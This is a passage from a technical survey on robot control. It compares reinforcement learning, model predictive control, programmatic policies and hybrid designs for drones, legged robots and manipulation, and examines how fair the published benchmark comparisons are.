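Song and colleagues tested two explanations for why the learned policy had won. Reinforcement learning might be better than MPC at optimising the same objective, or it might optimise a more useful one. They separated these explanations by changing either the method or the objective.

| Method | Objective | Simple model | Realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
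| MPC | Follow the planned trajectory | Fast laps | Fails |
| Reinforcement learning | Follow the planned trajectory | Fast laps | Fails |
| Reinforcement learning | Progress towards the gates | Fast laps | Passes every gate |

When both methods tried to follow the trajectory, MPC stayed closer to it on average, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. Rewarding the learned policy for gate progress instead made it robust, even without domain randomisation. Song and colleagues conclude that learning won because it optimised a better objective. They argue that splitting the problem into a plan and a controller limits what the controller can do, because it must treat any departure from the plan as an error, even when the plan has become impossible to fly.

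The experiment supports this for the drone tested, but the table has no row for MPC with the gate objective. Standard MPC methods can't optimise that objective because it lacks the smooth, single-valley shape they need. The freedom to choose a better objective is therefore an advantage of reinforcement learning as an optimiser, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Gate progress isn't the true goal of the race either. If we ignore the rotation penalty and add up the rewards on the way to a gate, the intermediate distances cancel:

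$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left( \lVert g - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g - p_k \rVert \right) = \lVert g - p_0 \rVert - \lVert g - p_T \rVert$$

Progress toward the next gate is a good but imperfect substitute for lap time. A drone that starts 10 metres from the gate earns 10 points for reaching it, however long it takes. Speed matters only because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, covering the distance evenly in 20 steps is worth about 9.1 points, compared with about 8.3 for 40 steps. The faster drone can also start earning points for the next gate sooner.

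Contouring control already rewards progress. *Race to Recovery* notes that the first superhuman policy in the racing game Gran Turismo was rewarded for progress along the centre of the track and penalised for hitting walls. The paper describes this as the contouring objective without the planner. A learned controller therefore does not always need a new objective to excel.

The strongest test was *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024), which improved MPC by making three changes to contouring control. It added a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate and required every plan to stay inside it, so the controller no longer had to trade speed against the risk of hitting a gate. It also corrected the physics model with data from real flights and automatically tuned the controller's settings to minimise lap time. The drone flew at more than 80 km/h, never hit a gate in simulation or in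 real tests, and matched the lap times of the best learned policy.

Two of these changes, the tunnel and the tuning, brought the controller's objective closer to the real aim of the race, which fits Song and colleagues' explanation. But the controller still follows a reference path, so following one had not prevented it from matching the network. Romero and Davide Scaramuzza worked on both studies, so the second team is unlikely to have simply understood the method better. Because the final system includes all three changes, we can't tell from its result how much of the original gap came from the objective and how much from the model.

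The objective explains even less of the learned controllers' advantage in legged locomotion. Hwangbo and colleagues gave both controllers the same task of following speed and direction commands. The network's advantages were that it was trained with an accurate motor model and was not restricted to a prescribed gait or posture. The Atlas fridge policy was even rewarded for staying close to an animation, so it followed a reference much as MPC would. Training on varied fridges probably explains its robustness better than its objective does.

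### The same training for a structured controller

A model predictive control (MPC) pipeline uses a model and a planner to choose each step. No written rule connects a stumble to the next step, so the pipeline is not a programmatic policy. A network that beats MPC has therefore beaten only a particular model and planner. A formula or state machine trained for the same objective might do better or worse than that pipeline.

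Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tried this with a drone that had to follow a moving target. Their formula, known as a *geometric controller*, first calculates the acceleration the drone needs:

$$a = k_p(p^{\text{ref}} - p) + k_v(v^{\text{ref}} - v) + a^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, and $a^{\text{ref}}$ is the target's acceleration. After allowing for gravity, the controller tilts the drone so that its thrust produces $a$, using a second formula of the same kind for the angles. The controller has eight numbers to tune, while the network had about 138,000, in three layers of 256 units.

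Earlier comparisons had often trained the network on the real task but left the formula with settings chosen for hovering. Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both for the same reward, and most of the network's lead disappeared. The formula was more accurate once the drone had settled onto its course, while the network recovered faster from a bad start and did better on more agile manoeuvres. Training on a good objective can therefore improve a formula too. But someone still has to supply the target's path, and choosing the path is much of the problem in a race, so this result doesn't show that a formula with eight settings could win one.

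None of the studies described here includes the equivalent test for legs, which would mean training a readable program on rough terrain with varied physics and then running it on a real robot. The walking programs that coding agents wrote for ControlHarbor coped with weaker motors better than a standard network, but they were tested only in simulation, on flat ground and with exact readings. Outdoors, a program would also have to infer from noisy readings whether a foot had slipped. The engineered controllers used hand-tuned thresholds for this, while Lee and colleagues' network learned to do it from the history of readings, which they think was crucial to its success. Part of the engineered controllers' loss on rough ground was therefore a perception gap. Better thresholds, trained in the same simulator, might close some of it.

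### Where MPC still holds its own

MPC has an advantage when the task changes after deployment. A learned policy is tied to the reward it was trained on (*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, 2025), whereas an engineer can give MPC a new goal or limit and see the effect at once. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) built an interface for adjusting the behaviour while the robot is moving. Their controller uses a standard optimisation method with a general-purpose simulator as its model. With little adaptation from simulation, it made a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and a full-sized humanoid walk.

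Faster simulators have also made MPC less dependent on simplified models and fixed gaits. Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a controller that simulates many possible movements in parallel at every step and uses the results to choose the next action. A real four-legged robot used it to climb a box about as tall as itself. The demonstration didn't include a learned policy for comparison, so it shows that MPC can do the task, but not that it does it better than a learned policy.

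Hard limits are easier to build into a planner than into a network. *LOONG* (2026) uses contouring control to fly a small drone quickly among obstacles, and requires the first part of every plan to stay inside space known to be free. Applying the limit to the whole plan would be safer in theory, but the drone would slow down whenever the free space ahead narrowed. The guarantee holds only if the map and the physics model are accurate.

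For slow walking, which controller is better can depend on the robot's purpose. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025) found that a model-based planner with learned settings used less energy than a purely learned policy at speeds up to about 0.6 m/s, but the learned policy did better at higher speeds. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) used MPC for a robot that has to walk quietly beside a blind person. The researchers measured noise at the height of the person's ear and improved the model of the robot's body rotation to keep it stable when stepping slowly.

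Model predictive control (MPC) also remains in use alongside learning. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy set when each foot of a 120 kg robot should touch the ground, and MPC computed the forces. At Boston Dynamics, people steer Atlas through its MPC controller to record the demonstrations that train its newer neural policies.

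## Are comparisons of programs and networks fair?

Many comparisons aren't fair, and the bias can favour either side. Earlier studies found that programs perform better than networks in conditions unlike those in training, but much of that advantage disappeared when another team retrained the networks with fewer inputs or a reward that favoured caution. In robot manipulation, a popular benchmark made learned policies look better than they were, while some recent tests gave programs information that the networks lacked.

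Researchers call success under new conditions *out-of-distribution generalisation*. Developers usually measure the interpretability tax under familiar conditions, so their measurements leave out this kind of success. If a program scored 10 points lower than a network under familiar conditions but kept working under new conditions where the network failed, performance alone could justify the restriction.

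### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined four papers that had reported that programs generalise better than networks. Two of them used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The first of these, from 2018, introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which looks for a program that imitates a trained network and then improves the program by local search. The resulting programs, which switched between PID controllers, lapped more slowly than the networks on the training tracks but finished every new track, while the networks crashed on all of them.

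Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalised because they drove slowly, not because they were programs. To test this, they changed the network's reward, which at each step is

$$r = \beta V_x \cos\theta - |V_x \sin\theta| - V_x |d|$$

Here $V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and straying from the centre. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, and the new ones used $\beta = 0.5$.

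For a car moving forwards, the formula becomes

$$r = V_x\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right)$$

so driving faster pays only while the bracket is positive. Suppose the car is 10 degrees off the track's direction and $d = 0.3$. With $\beta = 1$, the bracket is about 0.51, so the network earns a good deal by speeding up. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 0.02, and extra speed earns almost nothing.

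The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. For the cautious network, the brackets give the number of trained copies that finished the new track, out of those that had learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
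| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks show that neural policies can avoid these crashes. But the counts in brackets leave out the networks that never learned to drive. Only 13 of 30 training runs (43%) produced a network that could complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 (27%) produced one that could complete Aalborg. A new training run on G-Track-1 would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of producing a network that could also finish G-Track-2.

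The program's perfect record is not very informative either, because it covers only three trained copies. A method that succeeded 60% of the time would still succeed in all three about one time in five. Verma and colleagues used 25 random seeds in their 2019 follow-up and warned that TORCS can give different results even with a fixed seed.

Slow driving may not fully explain why the programs can finish new tracks. On G-Track-1, the program lapped 16 seconds faster than the cautious network and still finished both new tracks. On Aalborg and its two test tracks, the cautious network was faster than the program. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash too if a better search made them faster on the training tracks. If they are right, the programs looked robust because the search failed to find faster ones. Testing this would require optimising the programs harder, which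 the re-run did not do.

### Grid worlds and parking spaces

The third paper used Karel, a simulated agent that moves about a grid and can pick up or put down markers. A method called LEAPS generated programs for Karel on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, and the programs were then tested on grids of 100 by 100. The programs used simple readings, such as whether the cell in front was clear. One of the original networks received the whole grid instead, and another received local readings and had a built-in memory.

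Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network on the local readings and its own last action. The last action matters because the neighbouring cells can look the same in different situations, such as going up and going down a staircase. The table shows average returns on the large grids. The best possible return is 1.

| Task | Program | Network with whole grid | Network with memory | Small network with last action |
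|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The small network matched the program on two tasks and beat it on two more, while every method failed on Harvester. The maze result shows why less information can help. An agent that senses only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size, whereas an agent given a map of a small maze can learn habits that depend on that map.

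However, the network also received much more tuning. Rajabpour and colleagues searched a grid of 216 combinations of settings and ran each three times. They copied the program's scores from the original paper, which used five seeds. The network's wins on TopOff and FourCorner may therefore reflect the extra tuning as well as the type of policy.

In Parking, the fourth paper's benchmark, a car has to pull out of a space between two parked cars. The gap between those cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in testing. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, and tried each from 100 starting positions.

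| Result | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Copies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Copies that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The researchers concluded that the programs generalised slightly better, partly because their success rate fell less. That measure favours weak policies, since a policy that always fails can't get worse. The last row is also weak evidence, because even if each network had the same 1 in 15 chance as a state machine of solving every test start, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 15 did. The original benchmark had no reward, only a safety check, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to design a reward for the network.

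### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 paper argued that these benchmarks understate the value of programs because networks can also solve the tasks in them. It recommended tasks that need a *stack* or a *queue*, data structures that store items and return them in a fixed order, because networks have trouble learning to use them.

Rajabpour and colleagues built SparseMaze, a maze task whose wide corridors make wall-following fail. A search driven by a language model produced a program that uses breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start one step at a time and keeps the unexplored cells in a queue. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cell mazes, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

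The SparseMaze experiment breaks the researchers' own rule that programs and networks should receive equal observations. The published program reads a complete map of the walls and the position of the goal, while the network appears to have received only readings from neighbouring cells. The experiment doesn't test whether a network with the full map would also fail.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, returns to TORCS, Karel and Parking but moves away from the argument that benchmarks undervalue programs. It attributes much of the programs' apparent advantage to uncontrolled differences between experiments and concludes that networks with the modified training can match or outperform programs. On the project's web page, Rajabpour and colleagues still propose SparseMaze as a benchmark.

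The 2026 version also gives two requirements for a type of policy to generalise. The type must include a policy that generalises, and the search method must be able to find it. These correspond to the representation gap and the search gap, measured under new conditions. In the three benchmarks, the programming languages and the networks could express similar policies, so the new inputs and rewards helped mainly by making good networks easier to find.

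Writing a policy as a program helps it generalise when the task needs something that the language makes easy to express and find, such as a queue. This is close to a truism, but it means that a developer should ask whether the language suits the task, because being a program isn't enough to make a policy generalise.

### Memorised layouts

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that many researchers use to compare vision-language-action models (VLAs), was biased in favour of networks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the test tasks were the same as the training tasks, except for tiny shifts in where objects started. VLAs scored above 90%, but a model could reach that score by repeating memorised movements.

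Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing the scenes and instructions. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement.

Moving the objects lowered success rates the most. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, two VLAs, always failed once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ always failed beyond roughly 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 38% of episodes and the other two in none. Success rates fell less when an object's appearance changed, but Zhou and colleagues think this is also a sign of overfitting, since a policy that replays a movement doesn't need to recognise the object.

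These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated that learned policies kept a median of only 12% to 16% of their success when RoboDojo randomised the layouts. Code-Only-as-Policy (COAP), the fixed library of robot code, kept 70%.

LIBERO-PRO can also be unfair to learned policies. The VLAs trained on the original layouts and never practised on the changed ones, but some coding agents do. In *Encore* (2026), for example, an agent tests and revises its program on the changed tasks before the final evaluation. RHO is a closer match for the VLAs because, according to Huang and colleagues, it developed its code over 63 rounds on the original LIBERO tasks only.

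Many published tables also combine results from different experiments. Huang and colleagues took the VLA scores in their LIBERO-PRO comparison from other papers, and one of the rival coding systems was tested from only 10 starting states per task instead of 50. *RegHarness* (2026) lists every known difference between the five systems it compares and treats each result as a comparison of whole systems. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) runs all its policies in the same test software and measures how far each policy's score falls below its score in unchanged scenes. As in Parking, the size of the drop is informative only alongside the scores.

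### Help for one side only

VLAs usually learn from demonstrations, which show the intended result as well as the movements, while a coding agent may receive only a one-sentence instruction. *Encore* measured the effect of giving a coding agent a few demonstrations to study. The agent's first program succeeded on half of the changed LIBERO tasks with demonstrations and on one task without them. On RoboDojo tasks whose instructions leave the goal unstated, no program succeeded without demonstrations. If only the VLA has demonstrations, a comparison on such tasks partly tests how clear the instruction is.

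Programs get other kinds of help. Hu and colleagues call COAP's reliance on published object shapes and camera settings "a major limitation". Some agents get even more information. FAEA, for example, has access to the simulator's internal state, according to *Embodied First Exam* (2026). A program's score can also reflect the work of whoever wrote its primitives, as in the CaP-X experiments.

A step limit can make a good policy fail. In the large Karel mazes, an agent that follows the wall may have to walk most of the corridors in a 10,000-cell grid. Rajabpour and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps for these mazes, but only 1,000 for StairClimber. With 1,000 steps in the maze, a correct policy could have scored zero. In robot tests, a longer limit favours policies that retry after a failure over those that succeed quickly or not at all.

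Unequal tuning can favour either side. It helped the networks in both Karel and the early drone comparisons.

### What 25 episodes can settle

Ge and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 with a set of agent-written tools on five RoboDojo tasks. It succeeded in 60.0% of episodes, against 58.1% for the best learned policy on the public leaderboard. The 60.0% is 15 successes in 25 episodes, and the *Wilson interval*, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

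$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p = 0.6$ is the observed rate, $n = 25$ is the number of episodes, and $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. The result is

$$\frac{0.677 \pm 0.207}{1.154} \approx 0.41 \text{ to } 0.77$$

The agent's true rate could therefore be well below or well above the learned policy's 58.1%. Researchers would need about 380 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 50%. They would need more than 10,000 per policy to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.9 points.

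The choice of tasks also affects which method scores higher. The agent leads when averaged over all five tasks, but without the block-swapping task, the learned policy, Simate-beta, leads by 63.0% to 55.0%. Simate-beta averages only 28.0% on the whole benchmark, so these five tasks suit it unusually well.

Testing both methods on identical layouts gives more information per episode, because layout difficulty then affects both equally. Repeated runs are still necessary. Hu and colleagues found that the same COAP program's number of successes could rise or fall by one to three when they repeated an evaluation.

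### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Both policies receive the same sensor readings, and both developers have the same access to object shapes and true positions.
2. Both sides get comparable human help, including demonstrations, primitives and written advice.
3. Both sides optimise the same objective and have similar budgets for tuning and practice.
4. The researchers test both policies themselves, on the same unseen layouts and with the same step limits.
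5. The results include failed training runs, not just the copies that learned.
6. There are enough episodes to detect a difference of the size reported, and the researchers give an interval.

The table applies the checklist to four results.

| Result | What was equal | What was unequal or missing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: COAP 70.2%, best VLA 28.0% | Official layouts and judge, 150 episodes per task | COAP had object shapes and, during development, true positions. The VLA had demonstrations. | COAP leads on this benchmark, but the lead may shrink elsewhere |
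| *ACE-CaP-0*: programs on a real robot | Nothing to compare | No learned policy on the same tasks | No ranking |
| Ge and colleagues: agent 60.0%, best learned policy 58.1% | The same five tasks | Different test protocols, and only 25 episodes for the agent | No ranking |
| Kunapuli and colleagues: drone formula and network | The same reward, with both sides optimised for it | Someone had to supply the path | Fair for following a path, but not a test of racing |

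COAP's 42-point lead is too large to be a sampling error, so the main doubt is how much the published shapes contributed to it. One test would be to give the VLA developers the same shapes to create extra training scenes. Another would be to make COAP estimate the shapes from its own cameras.

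## Do hybrid designs remove the cost or move it?

Hybrid designs, which combine readable code with trained networks, often recover the performance that a purely programmatic policy loses. Most do so by letting a network make important decisions, which replaces part of the performance cost with behaviour that nobody can read. Designs that use a simple rule to limit what the network can do reduce the overall cost, but such rules cover only the dangers that their designers specified.

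Judging a hybrid fairly requires measuring both how much performance it regains and how much of its behaviour a network now decides. The table groups the common designs by which part stays readable.

| Design | What people can still read | What a network decides |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered controller with a learned correction | The main formula and the limit on the correction | Small adjustments |
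| Model predictive control (MPC) with learned parts | The physics model and the planner | What the plan should aim for, or how to carry it out |
| Program that calls learned skills | The order of steps and the checks between them | Perception and the movements within each skill |
| Language model that chooses among coded tools | How each tool moves the robot | Which tool comes next, and where to use it |
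| Safety filter around a network | The limits | Everything within the limits |

### A learned correction with a limit

The most cautious hybrid keeps an engineered controller and lets a network adjust its output by a limited amount:

$$u = u_{\text{program}}(x) + \text{clip}\left(u_{\text{network}}(x),\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Here $x$ is the observation, and "clip" limits the correction to at most $\delta$ in size. PROPEL, described earlier, also adds a network's output to a program's, but it discards the network after training, while this design keeps it.

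The limit makes a proof possible without any knowledge of the network. Suppose that the program alone shrinks the robot's distance from its target, $e$, by a factor $a$ at each step, and that the correction can push the robot at most $\delta$ further away. Then

$$e_{k+1} \le a\,e_k + \delta$$

and after many steps the error is at most about

$$\delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-a}$$

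With $a = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$ mm, the robot ends up within 5 mm of its target whatever the network outputs. Raising $\delta$ to 20 mm would allow the network to correct a badly placed grasp, but the robot could then miss by up to 10 cm. The designer therefore has to trade performance against the strength of the guarantee. The method suits tasks where the program is already nearly right, since a correction of a few millimetres is too small to produce a different kind of grasp.

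### MPC with learned parts

In drone racing, networks beat MPC partly because they could optimise a more useful objective. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, tried to get the same benefit by letting a network write the objective for MPC. At every control step:

1. The network receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates.
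2. It outputs a set of weights, $Q_k$ and $p_k$, for each step of the plan.
3. MPC finds the commands that minimise the formula below without exceeding the motors' limits.
4. The drone carries out the first command, and the cycle starts again.

$$\sum_{k} \left( z_k^\top Q_k z_k + p_k^\top z_k \right)$$

Here $z_k$ contains the drone's predicted state and command at step $k$. During training, the algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would change the planned command, so reinforcement learning can adjust the network through the planner.

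The table shows success rates and average speeds in a detailed simulator. The last column gives results with an added gust whose force is 1.5 times the drone's weight, which none of the controllers had encountered in training.

| Controller | Horizontal course | Vertical course | Vertical course with gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 74.8%, 7.7 m/s | 53.6%, 10.6 m/s | 6.5%, 10.7 m/s |
| MPC following a planned path | 64.9%, 4.2 m/s | 72.3%, 4.3 m/s | 0%, 6.4 m/s |
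| MPC with a learned objective | 90.4%, 6.5 m/s | 64.5%, 10.1 m/s | 83.3%, 10.8 m/s |

The hybrid was slightly slower in calm air but far more reliable in the gust. Plain MPC was the most reliable on the calm vertical course, but it flew at less than half the speed. On a real drone, the hybrid reached 21 m/s, and Romero and colleagues report that it raced as well as the best networks. By the first of the two measurements, this hybrid recovers essentially all of the lost performance.

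The second measurement is less favorable. An engineer can still read the physics model and see the drone's planned path. The planner also guarantees that commands stay within the motors' limits, but this version can't enforce limits on the drone's state, such as a zone it must not enter. The network now sets the objective, which an engineer used to write, and changes it at every step. If a drone has 10 state variables and 4 commands and plans 5 steps ahead, the network sets $2 \times 5 \times 14 = 140$ weights each time. An engineer could print them to see which errors the planner penalizes most, but not why the network, which has two hidden layers of 512 units, chose those weights. Each weight can be anything from 0.1 to 100,000, so the network can make almost any part of the objective dominate.

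The design also takes more computation than a plain network, because the drone must solve an optimisation problem for each action and training requires millions of solutions. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) rewrote the solver for graphics processors, making it ten to a hundred times faster overall. In simulated races, their drone's lap times were comparable to a plain network's and sometimes better.

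*DTC* (Deep Tracking Control; Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) divides the work the other way round for a walking robot. An optimiser chooses where each foot should land, and a trained network puts it there. Reinforcement learning has difficulty with stepping stones and gaps because, early in training, the robot almost never lands on a valid foothold and so gets little reward to learn from. The optimiser supplies those footholds, and the network enables the robot to recover from slips and pushes. The trained network could also follow footholds from planning methods not used in its training.

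This arrangement leaves the more useful half readable. An engineer can see which stone the robot is aiming for and forbid it, whereas the objective in the drone's planner is opaque. But the network is not guaranteed to place the foot where the optimiser specifies.

### Programs that call learned skills

A program can keep control of the overall task and hand the difficult movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA). With invented function names:

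```
for item in find_objects("dirty dishes"):
    run_vla("put the " + item + " in the tub", stop_when=looks_finished)
    if not in_tub(item): try_again(item)
```

When a program calls a VLA as a skill, the order of work is easy to read and change, but the VLA doesn't report when it has finished. *MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a second network that checks the camera images about twice a second and stops the VLA when the skill succeeds or needs a new plan. The system is a coding agent that writes a program for one step of a task, examines the result, and then either moves on or rewrites the code. In a preliminary case study on clearing a table, adding the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ as a callable skill raised average progress from 89% to 94% and made the work 2.3 times faster.

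The agent's main results came without the VLA. It made more progress than $\pi_{0.5}$ on six of eight tabletop tasks with a real arm, with five trials per task. It averaged 88% on turning a cube, compared with 30% for $\pi_{0.5}$, while $\pi_{0.5}$ was better at folding a towel and hanging up a mug. These scores include partial progress, so they are higher than success rates would be.

A further experiment on three of the tasks measured how much performance depends on the code around the tools, called the *harness*. The harness bundles error-prone sequences into single functions, includes instructions for combining these functions, and checks each result. Average progress was 76.9% with the full harness and all the tools for perception, grasping and geometry. It fell to 32.3% with the harness but only the most basic tools, and to 33.0% with all the tools but no harness. Good learned components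 were therefore much less useful when nobody had written down how to use them.

Repairs remain easy in this design. When the robot failed to grasp a whiteboard eraser, the agent changed one line to lower the gripper, and the next attempt worked. But a condition can be easy to read without showing how it is judged. In the program above, `looks_finished` reads like a rule, although a network decides whether it is true. People checked 372 of the agent's judgements about whether a step had succeeded and found that 89.8% were right, but about 15% of its reports of success were wrong.

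### A language model choosing among coded tools

URAI, the robot interface that Ge and colleagues presented in September 2026, reverses the roles by having code carry out the movements and a language model decide what to do next. A coding agent first writes tools such as `pick_and_place` and `push_button`, which the researchers then freeze. During the task, the language model processes images and picks a tool and a point in the image. It waits while the tool approaches, grasps, carries and releases the object, then processes new images.

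The most informative experiment kept the same thirteen tools and changed only whether the model or a program it had written made the decisions between tool calls. In one condition, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra decided what to do after every tool call. In the other, the same model could inspect the scene and try out plans without moving the robot, but then had to write one program that ran to the end without the model's involvement. Each model had five attempts at each of five simulated RoboDojo tasks. The table combines the two models' results.

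| Task | Program written in advance | Model decides after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Swap two blocks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stack three blocks | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total | 12 of 50 (24%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

Both conditions used the same starting layouts, so the results can be compared in pairs. Only the model that kept deciding succeeded in 17 pairs, and only the program did in one. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. Half of the model's 16 extra successes came from swapping blocks, which takes three moves with a button press after each, so one unnoticed mistake can ruin the rest. Without that task, the model succeeded 19 times out of 40 and the program 11.

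These results seem to conflict with Code-Only-as-Policy (COAP), whose fixed programs succeeded in about 70% of episodes across RoboDojo without any network. The main difference is that COAP's coding agents tested and revised their programs over many rounds, whereas the model in the URAI experiment had to write a program for a single episode without ever seeing the robot move. It had at most 45 minutes to write and run the program. The model had to foresee every slip, and its program could detect one only from depth measurements, tool replies and whatever image processing the model could write in basic Python.

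The 24% therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of finding a good program. It measures how well a model can plan for a scene in advance, not how well a debugged program can perform. A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, so the tools allowed much better results.

An engineer can inspect the code of each URAI tool and a short log of the calls, but the code doesn't determine which tool comes next. Opus 5.5 averaged 3.5 motion calls per episode and Astra averaged 5.6, each with a named tool and its settings. Before the arm moves, ordinary code checks the whole path and rejects it if the arm can't follow it or would hit something included in the collision model. On the real robot, the collision model includes the arms and the table, but not every cup on the table.

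### A language model supervising a VLA

Some hybrids combine two networks and leave hardly any of the policy readable. The most detailed study of such a hybrid is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). In it, $\pi_{0.5}$, trained on RoboDojo, proposed movements as joint angles, which ordinary geometry converted into gripper positions. Astra then accepted, changed or rejected each proposal before the robot moved. The token counts, presumably averages per episode, measure how much text and imagery Astra processed.

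| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 6.91% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals, VLA carries them out unchecked | 5.83% | 0.39 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| Astra reviews each VLA movement | 23.61% | 7.66 |
| Astra reviews four VLA movements at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.57 |
| Astra reviews two VLA movements at a time, after studying demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.34 |

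Setting subgoals for the VLA didn't help, so its main problem was carrying out the movements rather than knowing the goal. Reviewing the VLA's proposals raised success by 10 points over Astra alone, and demonstrations raised it by 14. Together they raised it by almost 39 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a million tokens cost about a dollar, because nearly all of them are repeated input, which is cheap. Combining review with demonstrations therefore costs about $19, compared with about $3 for review without demonstrations.

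Before testing, Astra studied ten demonstrations of each task that had them and wrote a readable package of notes, reference movements, images, checks and Python functions. The package then stayed fixed, but it doesn't determine the robot's behaviour, because Astra decides during the task which parts to use and how to adapt them.

A related experiment suggests leaving the calculation of joint angles to code. Astra alone succeeded 9.72% of the time when it had to specify the angles itself, and 18.06% when it gave a direction and a distance and ordinary code calculated the angles.

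Cai and colleagues also gave Astra up to ten times the normal number of steps, with demonstrations but without the VLA. Success rose from 27.6% to 81.9% over 210 RoboDojo episodes, and from 15.0% to 87.5% on the precision tasks, because Astra could detect a miss and try again. Extra steps can't undo a spill, however, and success at pouring liquid into a cup stayed at three out of five. The higher score isn't comparable with COAP's 70%, because COAP kept to the normal limits.

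Astra also did well with simulated robot hands. On DexJoCo, a set of tasks such as folding glasses, it reached 78.2% with the normal limit and 87.3% with the longer one, while $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 40.3%. On Bench2Dex, Astra scored 25.6% and 61.5%, against 25.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$. In *PyRUA-Dex*, both the fixed programs and the best trained policy had scored about as high as Astra did with the longer limit, so the two studies probably tested under different conditions.

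The simulator paused while Astra was computing, so computation during retries didn't count toward the time limit. The normal RoboDojo limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but an episode took an average of 55 minutes of computation, and more than three hours with the longer limit. On physical robots, where the researchers had no demonstrations and normally allowed an hour, results depended heavily on the task. Across eight robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug, although it had plugged in the simulated charger in all five episodes with the longer limit. On one arm, two of three insertion attempts ended when the robot detected a collision and shut down.

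Eleven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. The program in *ACE-CaP-0*, by contrast, plugged in a charger 30 times out of 30 after practice on the physical robot. The plugs and robots differed, so this doesn't rank the two methods, but a supervising language model is no substitute for practice. A little code helped in another test, where Astra failed in all three attempts to grasp objects with a pair of robot hands, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping scripts for it.

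### A checked filter around a network

A *safety filter* lets a network control the robot but checks each command before the motors receive it. Take a wheeled robot that moves towards a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$. It can stop in time if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

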